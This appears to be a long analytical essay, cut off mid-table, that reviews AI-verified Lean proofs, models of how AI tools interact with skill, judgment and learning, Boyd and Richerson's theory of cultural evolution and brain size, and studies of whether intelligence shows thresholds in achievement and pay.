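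Writing a proof in Lean used to take a great deal of skill and time. Volunteers spent their weekends translating the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. The work was finished only after a 2025 workshop where 57 early-career researchers spent five eight-hour days on what was left. AI has since reduced both the skill and the time needed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate and verify the company's proof about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Lean also gets easier to use as its library grows, because people can reuse lemmas that others have already proved. Meta has contributed more than 45,000 computer-checked definitions and results from 26 textbooks.

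Lean cannot check whether the code means what its author had in mind. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is incorrect, since at x = 0 the product is −1 but the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, but a user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would be wrong.

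They found mismatches of the same kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper still has to check the written proof.

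Someone competent still has to read the theorem's statement, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Comparing the two takes much less time than checking a proof, but it requires someone who understands both the problem and the code.

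Lean therefore complements the ability to state a problem correctly and to choose one worth solving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify even a trivial statement, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its new proofs "a form of raw research data", and it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. When proofs are easy to produce and check, more of the value depends on people who can interpret them.

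### Implementation skill and two kinds of judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, build an economic model around a similar division. A worker improves a product in rounds. In each round, the worker notices something to improve with probability γ. If the worker notices nothing, the work ends. Otherwise, the worker decides how much effort to put into the improvement. The chance of success depends on that effort, the worker's implementation skill, s, and the quality of the tool, θ. A successful step is valuable only if the worker knows what to do with it, which happens with probability α.

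A designer with good opportunity judgment (γ) sees what to change in a drawing, and software then makes the change quickly. A physician with good payoff judgment (α) knows how to treat a disease once a test or an AI system has identified it.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a tool replaces effort. It raises the chance of success or lowers the cost of trying, and it makes further effort less worthwhile. They also assume that tools and skill can substitute for each other, so their conclusion that tools are worth less to skilled workers follows almost directly. In the version they solve with specific formulas, the tool adds θ/s to the value of every opportunity, where s is the worker's skill, so a worker with half the skill gains twice as much.

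By contrast, cognitive tools always complement opportunity judgment in the model, because workers with better judgment get more opportunities, on average, to use them. Leaving aside any discount for later rounds, a worker with opportunity judgment γ can expect γ/(1 − γ) opportunities, which is one if γ is 0.5 and nine if γ is 0.9. A tool that adds 10 to the value of each opportunity is then worth 10 to the first worker and 90 to the second.

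The two effects can work in opposite directions in the same person. If an expert with s = 1 and a novice with s = 0.5 both have γ = 0.5, the tool is worth θ to the expert and 2θ to the novice. If the expert's γ is instead 0.9, the tool is worth 9θ to the expert, 4.5 times the novice's gain.

A tool complements payoff judgment only if it still raises the success rate after users cut back their own effort. Suppose that a correct diagnosis is worth 100 when the physician knows a treatment and nothing otherwise. If an AI system raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the improvement is worth 10 to a physician who always knows a treatment and 2 to one who knows a treatment a fifth of the time. But physicians with such a system may reduce their own effort so much that accuracy falls to 75%. The time saved could still make the system worth having, but the first physician loses 5 from the lower accuracy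 and the second loses only 1.

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain why computers seem to have increased inequality while AI has often reduced it within firms. If workers differ widely in implementation skill and less in opportunity judgment, a modest tool narrows the gaps between them by helping the less skilled, but a much better tool widens the gaps again by multiplying differences in judgment. Several workplace studies find that AI helps less skilled workers most, but few measure skill and judgment separately. Roldán-Monés (2024) came closest, with an experiment that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. These results fit the model if clarity depends mostly on implementation skill and the other three qualities mostly on judgment,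 but the judges' categories were not designed to separate the two.

A weak point is the assumption that γ stays the same when the worker adopts the tool. That is reasonable for drawing software, which only carries out instructions, but an AI system that suggests what to improve would raise γ directly. If it raised everyone's γ to 0.9, a worker who started at 0.5 would go from one expected opportunity to nine, while a worker already at 0.9 would gain none. The tool would then substitute for opportunity judgment in that part of the job.

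### How a tool can change its user's ability

The discussion so far has treated the user's ability as fixed, but people learn from some tools and lose skills to others. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) calls a tool complementary if the user still has the skill once the tool is gone, and competitive if not. This distinction differs from the one between complements and substitutes, since an abacus can replace mental arithmetic for a beginner and still teach it. Expert users go on to calculate on an imagined abacus.

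In Krakauer's model, c is a person's competence at one task without the tool, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x is the share of steps that the person hands over to the tool. Competence changes at the rate

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

People build competence when they do steps themselves and lose it when they hand steps over to the tool. The parameter r sets how fast competence rises towards a ceiling τ, and μ sets how fast it falls. The ceiling is the tool's transparency, Krakauer's term for how much of the tool's working a user can reconstruct. It is close to 1 for a map and low for satellite navigation, which gives directions without showing how it found the route.

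This equation alone has no threshold. With Krakauer's values of 1 for r and 1.2 for μ, and a fully transparent tool, someone who hands over 10% of the steps settles at a competence of 0.88, compared with 0.45 at 50% and 0.08 at 90%. The threshold comes from a second equation, in which people start relying on the tool much more once their competence drops below about one half. They then practice less, so their competence falls further and they rely on the tool even more.

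The result is two stable states, competence and dependence, over a wide range of tool availability (on a scale from 0 to 1). At an availability of 0.6, one person can remain at a competence of 0.99 and another at 0.19, and the tipping point between them is a competence of about 0.67. Above an availability of about 0.87, the competent state disappears and everyone ends up dependent. A dependent person recovers only if availability falls below about 0.38. A beginner who gets the tool before learning the skill becomes dependent at any availability above that level. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

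Parts of the model rest on good evidence. A meta-analysis of 53 studies found that people lose skills they don't practise. In Krakauer's fit to its results, cognitive skills decay about twice as fast as physical ones. Pilots' manual flying depends much more on recent practice than on total experience. A three-year study found that spatial memory declined more in drivers who used satellite navigation more, and the heavy users had not started with a worse sense of direction.

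Steady decay would produce the same findings, so they don't show that competence collapses at a threshold. Krakauer rates the support for two stable states as moderate and indirect. It comes mainly from accounts of pilots who lose confidence in flying by hand and then avoid it. The figures 0.38 and 0.87 follow from parameters that Krakauer chose, and no study has measured availability on that scale. In an extended version of the model, when a skill is hard enough to acquire and keep up, the two states merge and competence declines gradually. Krakauer proposes a direct test: raise the same people's access to a tool, then lower it, and see whether their skill returns at the same level of access at which it was lost.

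The role of transparency is also debatable. The ceiling τ limits everything a person learns, even from steps done without help, so in the model a skilled navigator who switches the device off and practises still cannot rise above what the device reveals. Krakauer says the model covers only people who always work with tools, but many drivers learn routes from road signs. The calculator is also an awkward example, because the limit of 0.87 for a well-trained user assumes a fully transparent tool, and pressing buttons on a calculator reveals very little about long division.

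### Learning when AI already knows the answer

In Krakauer's model, people gradually become dependent on tools. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, finds a similar split in a model where students choose how much to learn by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. AI solves problems up to difficulty d with probability p and never solves harder ones. A student of ability c solves every problem up to difficulty c and can leave the rest to AI.

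If c is below d, the student and AI together solve a share of the problems equal to c + p(d − c). The return to extra ability is then 1 − p, because it matters only when AI would have got the answer wrong. Above d, AI is no help and the return is 1. For students whose ability is fixed, AI substitutes for ability, and its benefit, p(d − c), falls to zero as c approaches d.

But students choose their ability, and the jump in the return from 1 − p to 1 splits them into two groups. Gao leaves the cost of learning general, but suppose AI solves problems of difficulty up to 0.6 half the time, and reaching ability c costs c²/(2t), where t is higher for students who learn easily. The best ability to choose is t/2 for a student who stays below AI's level and t for one who passes it. These choices are equally good when t is 0.8, so two almost identical students on either side of that point end up with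 abilities of about 0.4 and 0.8, and nobody ends up in between.

Without AI, both would have reached about 0.8. Even with AI's help, the student who stops at 0.4 solves only 50% of the problems instead of 80%, but saves enough effort to make up for the loss. Better AI raises the dividing line. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, only students with t above 0.86 learn beyond its level, and if its accuracy exceeds 80%, none do. But Gao notes that AI can also make learning easier. If it does so most for difficult material, more students will learn beyond its level.

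The result depends heavily on the sharp cutoff at d. Gao defends the cutoff by citing the sudden jumps in language models' test scores, and argues that even if these come from all-or-nothing scoring, students care about whether the whole answer is right. But the cutoff need not be perfectly sharp. In the example, AI's accuracy could fall gradually from 50% to zero around a difficulty of 0.6, and a gap in ability would remain as long as the decline took up less than 0.4 of the scale. The model's other simplifications may matter more: there is only one kind of ability, students never make mistakes on problems within their reach, and understanding has no benefit except solving more problems.

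Gao has not tested the model on data, but the paper describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), who gave some high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam as students who had practiced without AI, though the researchers had also given that version the correct solutions. These results support the claim that students learn less when AI does the work. They do not show a gap in ability near AI's level. Showing one would require test scores from many students who had used the same system for a long time.

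Krakauer's and Gao's models differ on whether partial restrictions help. In Krakauer's, reducing a dependent person's access from 0.9 to 0.6 changes little, because 0.6 is still well above 0.38. Gao recommends some exams without AI, mainly for students who overestimate its accuracy, but such exams would also change how much other students choose to learn. If they made up 40% of the marks in the example above, the return to learning below AI's level would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the dividing line would drop from 0.8 to about 0.71. A student with t = 0.75 would then reach an ability of 0.75 instead of stopping at 0.375.

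## Why large brains paid off for humans and not for other animals

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Since then, human brains have grown to three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have settled almost every habitat on land. No other animal has gained as much from a large brain, and many researchers think the difference depends on how much an animal can learn from others. In evolution, the payoff V is the number of surviving offspring, c is the animal's own mental ability, and T includes all the skills its companions already have. The same large brain may waste energy when T is small but be a great advantage when T is large.

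### What a large brain costs

The human brain uses about 16% of the body's resting energy, compared with 3% to 5% in a typical mammal, according to Walker in *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, an interview with two anthropologists who study how culture evolves. Large brains also take years to grow and to fill with useful knowledge. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) cites the idea that every species has a "grey ceiling", a brain size at which mothers would reproduce so slowly that the species might die out. Many birds have a higher ceiling than mammals because the fathers help to feed the young. Human mothers get a great deal of such help while other apes get hardly any, and the shortest interval between human births is little more than half that of other apes.

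In the interview with Patel, Shulman gives a similar account of the benefits and drawbacks of large brains, as part of his argument that AI models will keep improving as they grow. He starts from the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If that is right, our ancestors needed conditions in which the benefits of a bigger brain and a longer childhood kept outweighing the drawbacks, rather than a new kind of brain.

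Early death rules out a long childhood for many animals. Suppose predators and disease kill half the surviving young of a small mammal every three months. Half survive a three-month childhood, but only about one in 1,000 survives a childhood of 30 months. To make up for the extra deaths, each survivor of the longer childhood would have to produce about 500 times as many young. Large, long-lived animals lose a far smaller share of their young during a long childhood.

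The body matters too. Whales have big brains but no hands, so they can do less with a clever idea. Capuchin monkeys have hands and smash clams open with rocks, but Shulman points out that primates don't actively teach such techniques and easily lose them. Humans had hands, long lives, and companions who could teach them a great deal. Language made the teaching much more effective, though it need not have come first. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that language probably grew from a few gestures as part of the same process, with each new symbol making it easier to pass on the next idea.

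Even for humans, a still larger brain was not obviously worth the extra energy. Shulman cites a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability today, and a standard deviation in brain size of about 10%. By these figures, people whose brains are 10% larger than average score about four IQ points higher, and the extra tissue uses roughly another 2% of the body's energy. For most of history, that energy could also have gone into fighting an infection, surviving a famine or throwing a spear harder.

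### Boyd and Richerson's model

Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, asked when natural selection would favour the ability to copy. Many animals pick up habits from one another, but very few have cumulative culture, in which generations build on those habits until they can do things that no individual could have invented. Since cumulative culture has served humans so well, its rarity needs explaining.

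The model contains one useful skill, which adds D to an animal's fitness (its expected number of offspring). Individual learners discover the skill with probability δ. In each generation, there is a probability γ that the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless. Social learners watch n members of the previous generation and copy the skill if at least one of them has it. Otherwise, they try to discover it themselves and succeed with probability δ. The capacity to copy reduces fitness by K, whether or not it turns out to be useful. Each way of learning also reduces fitness, but these reductions cancel if they are equal.

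Copying makes a difference only if somebody the copier watches has the skill, the environment has stayed the same, and the copier would have failed alone. If π is the probability that at least one of the animals watched has the skill, copiers do better than individual learners when

π × (1 − γ) × (1 − δ) × D > K

Suppose δ is 0.05, γ is 0.01 and D is 1, and each copier watches one animal. When copiers are rare, that animal is almost certainly an individual learner, so π is 0.05. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.047. Copying spreads only if the brain it requires reduces fitness by less than that.

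The result is very different when everyone copies. After a change in the environment, 5% of the first generation discover the new skill. In the next generation, 5% copy it and 5% of the rest discover it, for a total of nearly 10%. Half the population has the skill after 13 more generations and 90% after 44, while the environment changes only about once in 100 generations. Averaged over time, π is δ/(γ + (1 − γ)δ), or 0.84. The left side rises to 0.79, so copying can persist at a cost almost 17 times as high as the one at which it can start.

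The formulas in the paper's appendix also cover mixed populations. The table assumes that K is 0.1.

| Share of animals that copy | Chance that the animal watched has the skill | Value of being able to copy | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.047 | −0.053 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.089 | −0.011 |
| 75% | 17% | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 33% | 0.306 | 0.206 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.790 | 0.690 |

The first copier is worse off for its ability, and so are its descendants until copiers make up about 56% of the population. Boyd and Richerson call this stretch an "adaptive valley". Natural selection cannot take a species across it, because an ability spreads only if it gives an advantage in the generation that has it.

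The value of copying stays flat and then rises steeply as the number of copiers, and with it the stock of skills, grows. The copier's brain is the same in every row. Greater individual ability, δ, first makes it easier for copying to start, then harder. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.5 provides more skilled animals to copy, and the highest cost at which copying can start rises from 0.047 to about 0.25. Raising δ further, to 0.95, brings that limit back down to 0.047, because an animal that nearly always finds the skill by itself gains little from copying.

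This version of the model has only one skill, which any animal might discover, so nothing in it is truly cumulative. In a second version, each learner moves its behaviour a small part of the way towards the best possible behaviour. A copier gains only one generation's progress from the animal it copies when copying is rare, but many generations' progress when copying is common. Boyd and Richerson therefore again conclude that copying is much harder to start than to keep.

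Simpler kinds of social learning can evolve without crossing the valley. A young monkey that follows its mother will find the foods she eats even if it never watches her eat, and this takes hardly any special ability. But it still has to learn everything for itself. If an early human ancestor found a better way to strike flakes from a stone, companions who merely spent time near the same stones would have to discover the method themselves, and the improvement would be lost when its inventor died. Later simulations in *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers* support this. Being drawn to the same places was enough to give groups different traditions, but improvements accumulated only when animals could learn by observation and the tasks were very hard.

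### Ways across the valley

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes this as a start-up problem. A bigger brain is worth having only if there is a stock of know-how to learn, but a species needs big brains to produce the know-how. He suggests that our ancestors got past the problem when they began living on the ground. Their hands were free, they came across tools that others had left behind, and predators forced them into larger groups, where they could watch more companions. Larger groups may also have encouraged lasting pairs, which gave children more relatives to learn from and more people to feed them. Henrich admits that this account is speculative. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the capacity to copy began as a side effect. An animal that could work out what its companions wanted could better predict what they would do, and the same ability would later help it learn from them.

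Watching more animals also makes the valley shallower. If a rare copier can watch 20 animals instead of one, and can tell which of them has the skill, it finds a skilled one 64% of the time. Copying can then start even if it reduces fitness by as much as about 0.60, up from 0.047. *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* (Denton, Ram and Feldman, 2023) confirmed that in the original model copying is harder to start than to keep only if copiers watch few enough others. When the population is finite, or when animals partly copy whatever is common or whoever is nearby, copying is harder to start than to keep even if they watch more. Chimpanzees probably learn from few enough others to be close to the difficult case. A male may meet about 20 other males in a lifetime, by the figures in Richerson and Boyd, but young chimpanzees learn important food-getting skills almost entirely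 from their mothers. Men in two hunter-gatherer societies, the Hadza and the Ache, see about 300 other men make tools.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in a simulation where brains, groups and copying evolved together over 200,000 generations. Bigger brains raised the death rate but held more knowledge, which reduced it. A culture counted as cumulative if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's level of knowledge alone. When the simulation started with copiers, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying passed about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When it started with individual learners, which is more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 1. Cumulative culture evolved most readily when ancestors were moderately good at learning alone, because copying rarely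 took hold among better learners and worse learners had little knowledge worth copying.

The simulation requires near-perfect copying, and the authors say they deliberately made things hard for copiers. An experiment that Boyd describes to Walker suggests that copying can succeed with far more errors. The cognitive scientist Bill Thompson asked people to work out a procedure for sorting, and only around one in ten managed it alone. About half of those who tried to copy a procedure got it wrong. But when people could see how well each procedure had performed, they copied the best ones so consistently that the best spread to everybody. Without that information, it stayed about as rare as invention alone would make it. Choosing the right person to copy can thus make up for much bad copying, at least among modern humans.

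Copying can also become less useful as more individuals do it. In a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, copiers never learn anything for themselves. As they multiply, fewer individuals track changes in the environment, and the population ends up no better off on average than if nobody copied. Boyd and Richerson's copiers avoid this problem because they try to learn the skill themselves when they see nobody who has it. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) adds that innovators may hide what they know from those who would copy it without giving anything in return, which leaves others nothing to build on. The paper uses models to examine whether kinship, choice of partners or competition between groups can make sharing worthwhile.

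Boyd and Richerson think that climate explains why a species crossed the threshold when it did. Genes can adapt to conditions that stay the same for very long periods, and individual learning can deal with changes within a lifetime. Culture has its greatest advantage when conditions change over centuries or a few thousand years, too fast for genes but slowly enough for grandparents' knowledge to be useful. Ice cores from Greenland show that the climate of the last ice age swung on that timescale. But Richerson says no records are detailed enough to show such swings between 3 and 1.5 million years ago, when brains in the human line began to grow, so their explanation of the timing remains a conjecture.

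### How well apes and children copy

If copying is what set humans apart, young children should beat apes by more at copying than at other tasks. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), a summary of Henrich's book, describes a study that gave 15 cognitive tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. Henrich takes it to show that the children's advantage was in social learning. Two-year-olds are a good comparison because they have not yet been to school or learned to use much technology.

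Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, report a closer test of copying. Researchers gave toddlers, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans eight tasks, each with two solutions. A member of the same species demonstrated one solution, and the researchers recorded whether the observer then used it. On the first attempt, only the toddlers showed any sign of copying. The apes showed some when the researchers combined all their attempts, but only in one of the two sets of tasks and only after a full demonstration. The toddlers also showed some sign of copying after seeing a failed attempt or just the end result.

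Chimpanzees also tend to stick to what they know. In another experiment, chimpanzees that had found their own way to earn food kept using it even when most of their group did something else. They switched when the alternative brought five times as much food. They can therefore learn from others when the reward is large enough, but they might not switch for the small improvements that make up most of cumulative culture.

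These tests may exaggerate the difference, because the children had grown up among people who taught them things all day, while the apes had lived mostly with other apes. Henrich and Tennie note that apes raised in close contact with humans are generally better at social learning, though they consider such apes a poor guide to wild ones. Some evidence also suggests that chimpanzees can build on an earlier technique. In *Acquisition of a socially learned tool use sequence in chimpanzee*, researchers trained one member of each of three captive groups to modify a tool for extracting juice, and the groups adopted the improved method. That is one step of accumulation, although the researchers supplied the improvement. It is consistent with Henrich and Tennie's view that accumulation depends on how often and how accurately animals copy. They think a little imitation often has the same effect as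 none because the skill dies out before anyone improves it.

### Skills that small groups lose

A group of excellent copiers can still lose skills if it is too small. Suppose making a good kayak is so hard that only one pupil in 100 does it as well as the best living builder. A group with 50 pupils in each generation has about a 40% chance of producing such a pupil, and a group with 500 has a chance of more than 99%. The chance of producing one in every generation for ten generations is about one in 10,000 for the smaller group and 94% for the larger. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, compare the process to a treadmill, since learners have to keep working just to maintain their skills.

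The best-known example is Tasmania. After rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, its people's toolkit gradually became simpler. Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small and isolated to maintain its more complex skills. Read (2006) asked in reply whether the simpler technology was adequate. This is a serious objection because a shorter list of tools is a loss only if the missing ones would still have been worth making. People who find an easier source of food, for example, have no reason to keep making fishing gear.

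The case of the Polar Inuit in the Arctic is easier to interpret. They lost their kayaks and their bows and arrows when a plague killed everyone who knew how to make them. Migrants from Baffin Island later brought the skills back, and the Polar Inuit took them up again, so the tools had clearly still been worth having. Neither the loss nor the recovery involved a change in anyone's intelligence.

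Comparisons across societies disagree on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010) studied fishing and other marine tools in ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Four of the five societies with little outside contact had fewer tools than expected for their population size, and four of the five with a lot of contact had more, though the effect of contact on complexity was only marginally significant. Collard and colleagues (2005) compared societies mostly in northern North America and found no effect of population size. Read's reanalysis also found none. Boyd and colleagues respond that those groups traded and mixed too much to be separated into distinct populations. Island populations have clearer boundaries, which makes the Oceanian study more convincing, but ten societies is a small sample.

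The theory also depends on whom people copy. The kayak example assumes that every pupil can find and copy the best builder. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reran an influential model with different copying rules and found that the effect of population size almost vanished when learners copied at random, and vanished when they copied the majority. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* found that population size generally mattered if everyone could identify the best individual, unless copying was full of errors. In the experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive generations of participants built paper planes, and the smaller populations improved the most. But one person can design a good paper plane, so the result may not apply to kayaks.

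### The long wait for farming

People with largely modern skeletons lived at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Our species spent more than nine-tenths of its existence without the crops and herds that later supported cities. Modern brains did not quickly lead to farming, however useful they were in farming societies.

Large brains also brought humans other large rewards. Starting about 60,000 years ago, humans spread from Africa into nearly every habitat on Earth, and by 10,000 years ago foragers lived everywhere except Antarctica and some remote islands. In each place they depended on tools suited to local conditions. The Central Inuit, for example, sewed caribou-skin clothing, heated snow houses with seal-fat lamps and hunted seals with harpoons made of many parts. Farming brought a second large rise in the payoff much later.

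One possible reason for the delay is that the brain kept changing in ways that bones do not reveal. Another is that useful knowledge takes a long time to build up. Boyd and colleagues note that North American blacksmiths took about a century to develop a better shape for the axe head. But they also cite a comparison by Charles Perreault in which the dimensions of pots, points and houses changed about 50 times as fast as those of teeth and bones. At that speed, slow accumulation alone doesn't easily explain a delay of nearly 200,000 years.

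Climate probably explains more. In the interview with Walker, Richerson says that the weather during the last ice age was colder, drier and wildly variable, and that plants had less carbon dioxide to grow on. Anyone who began to depend on a crop could have lost it when conditions changed. The climate became much calmer at the start of the current warm period, and within a few thousand years people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. A worldwide change in conditions explains that better than a genetic change in one population would.

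A later case shows how much one addition to T can change without any increase in intelligence. About 300 years ago, the American sweet potato reached the highlands of New Guinea, where it grew above the altitude at which malaria is common. The numbers of people and pigs rose sharply, and a large exchange economy gradually developed under ambitious local leaders.

### Individual ability, copying and numbers

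Individual problem-solving ability does not seem to fully explain human success, though it is the simplest explanation. Human brains did triple in size, and some evolutionary psychologists credit people with an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them overcome new challenges on their own. But in Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1846, that ability was not enough. Ice trapped his ships for two winters, the second at King William Island, where Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. The explorers had the same mental abilities as the Inuit and two years to use them, yet they all died. The comparison is not quite fair because more than a hundred men needed far more food than a small Inuit band. But they also failed to work out how to live there in smaller groups, and Boyd and colleagues describe this failure as typical of stranded explorers.

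Copying has stronger support. It separates toddlers from apes more clearly than problem-solving does, and it explains how people of similar ability can live in both the Arctic and the Kalahari. Capuchins are also clever and live in groups, but Boyd and Richerson cite laboratory evidence that they do not learn by observation. The main weakness is that nobody has measured how accurately people copy skills outside the laboratory. Among primates, brain size correlates at 0.69 with observed social learning, but Muthukrishna and colleagues report that this falls to 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* lists positive associations between primate brain volume and social learning, lifespan, group size and technical innovation. Since all of these go together, the correlations cannot show which came first.

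Group size explains little by itself. Many grazing animals live in large groups without developing any technology, and brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores. A larger group is useful mainly to animals that can learn from one another, because it supplies more inventions to copy and makes a skill less likely to be lost when its last expert dies.

The evidence therefore favours copying as the change that made the benefits of larger brains exceed their drawbacks. Individual ability was still necessary, since somebody has to invent what others copy, and group size affected how much knowledge survived. Each then increased the benefit of the others. Groups with more knowledge could feed more people, who produced and preserved more knowledge, and this made a brain that could hold it more useful.

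It is less clear that humans crossed a sharp threshold. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Brain size relative to body size then stayed flat until about 2 million years ago, when it began to rise steeply, which suggests that something had changed. But the rise went on for more than a million years. Boyd is confident that cumulative culture existed by 300,000 to 500,000 years ago and would bet that it existed at least a million years ago. Neither he nor Richerson expects to find a starting point for it, and Boyd thinks small pockets of technology may have appeared and vanished many times before. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks abrupt today partly because every species in between is extinct.

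## Whether people and countries show thresholds

People's scores on ability tests run from low to high without a gap, so researchers can compare people at any level with people slightly above them and see whether the payoff curve bends. Most of this research tests the claim, which Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) helped popularize, that ability stops mattering beyond a certain point. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, gives the usual figure as an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. Such a point would be a ceiling, where the return to ability falls, rather than a threshold, where it rises. The same data can reveal either, because both would bend the curve.

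### Ability and achievement

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, used four large data sets to look for a ceiling above which more ability stops improving performance. Performance rose with ability throughout, and often rose more steeply at the top of the ability scale than at the bottom. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, one data set contained the college entrance scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students at 110 American colleges. Another had aptitude scores and job ratings for more than 5,000 soldiers, and the other two followed school pupils into college. According to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011), the researchers first checked that high scorers were not bunched at the top of the test, which would have hidden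 differences between them. They then divided the ability scale into four segments, at the average and at one standard deviation on either side, and compared how steeply performance rose in each.

College grades are similar to test scores, so it is not surprising that one predicts the other. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) covers a wider range of outcomes, including work, health and social life, for 48,558 people in four American and British studies. Depending on the outcome, a straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people (correlations of about 0.04 to 0.51). Allowing the line to bend explained only another 0.1% on average. This is strong evidence against a large bend near the middle of the range or at an IQ of 120. It is weaker evidence about the top 1%, because that group is so small that even a sharp bend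 there would hardly affect the total.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Lubinski and Benbow (2021) review in *Intellectual Precocity*, gave children a college entrance test by the age of 13, when it was still hard enough to separate the very able from the able. More than 2,300 of those in the top 1% reported on their careers over 25 years later. In the top quarter of this group, 13.2% had a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter and about 1% of American adults. In the top quarter, 10.5% had an income in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter was no more likely than the average American to have such an income, although most Americans who do are older than the participants were.

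People often exaggerate these differences. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, published by RIOT IQ, a company that sells tests, reports that the top quarter was 3.01 times more likely to obtain a patent. But 3.01 is the ratio of the odds. The probabilities were 13.2% and 4.8%, so the top quarter was 2.75 times as likely to obtain one.

A more serious problem is that the children's surroundings also differed. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's article relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one such study had some form of accelerated education. If the most able children got the most help, part of their advantage came from T rather than c. A study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow, whose abstract appears in Infoproc's *Horsepower matters; psychometrics works* (2009), compared 1,586 participants with others who had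 the same level of degree. Within each level, those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after allowing for the quality of the university. These comparisons reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they don't account for other help, such as a good mentor at 14.

Choice of career can matter as much as extreme ability. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children with graduate students from leading American science and engineering programmes. By their mid-thirties, 26.6% of the former graduate students had a patent, compared with 19.0% of the top scorers selected for mathematical ability. The graduate students had gone into fields where patents are common.

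Some psychologists expect a ceiling on how much intelligence helps creativity. They argue that a scientist needs to be clever enough to get into a good laboratory and then needs other qualities. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little support for this. Several of the studies that reported a ceiling were small, and their estimates of where it was differed. But Wai and Brown also describe research that points to a lower threshold, since creative achievement was unlikely for people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood.

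### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

The strongest evidence for a ceiling comes from wages. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later pay. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

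This does not show that extra ability earns nothing above a certain level. The study compared the average ability of men at different wages, but measuring the return to ability requires comparing the average wages of men at different ability levels. The two comparisons can give very different results when luck affects wages. Suppose 1,000 men have high ability and 9,000 have moderate ability. Good jobs paying €80,000 go to 20% of the high-ability group and 5% of the moderate-ability group. A lucky break brings €300,000 to 1% of each group, and everyone else earns €30,000.

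| Income | High ability | Moderate ability | Share with high ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 790 | 8,460 | 9% |
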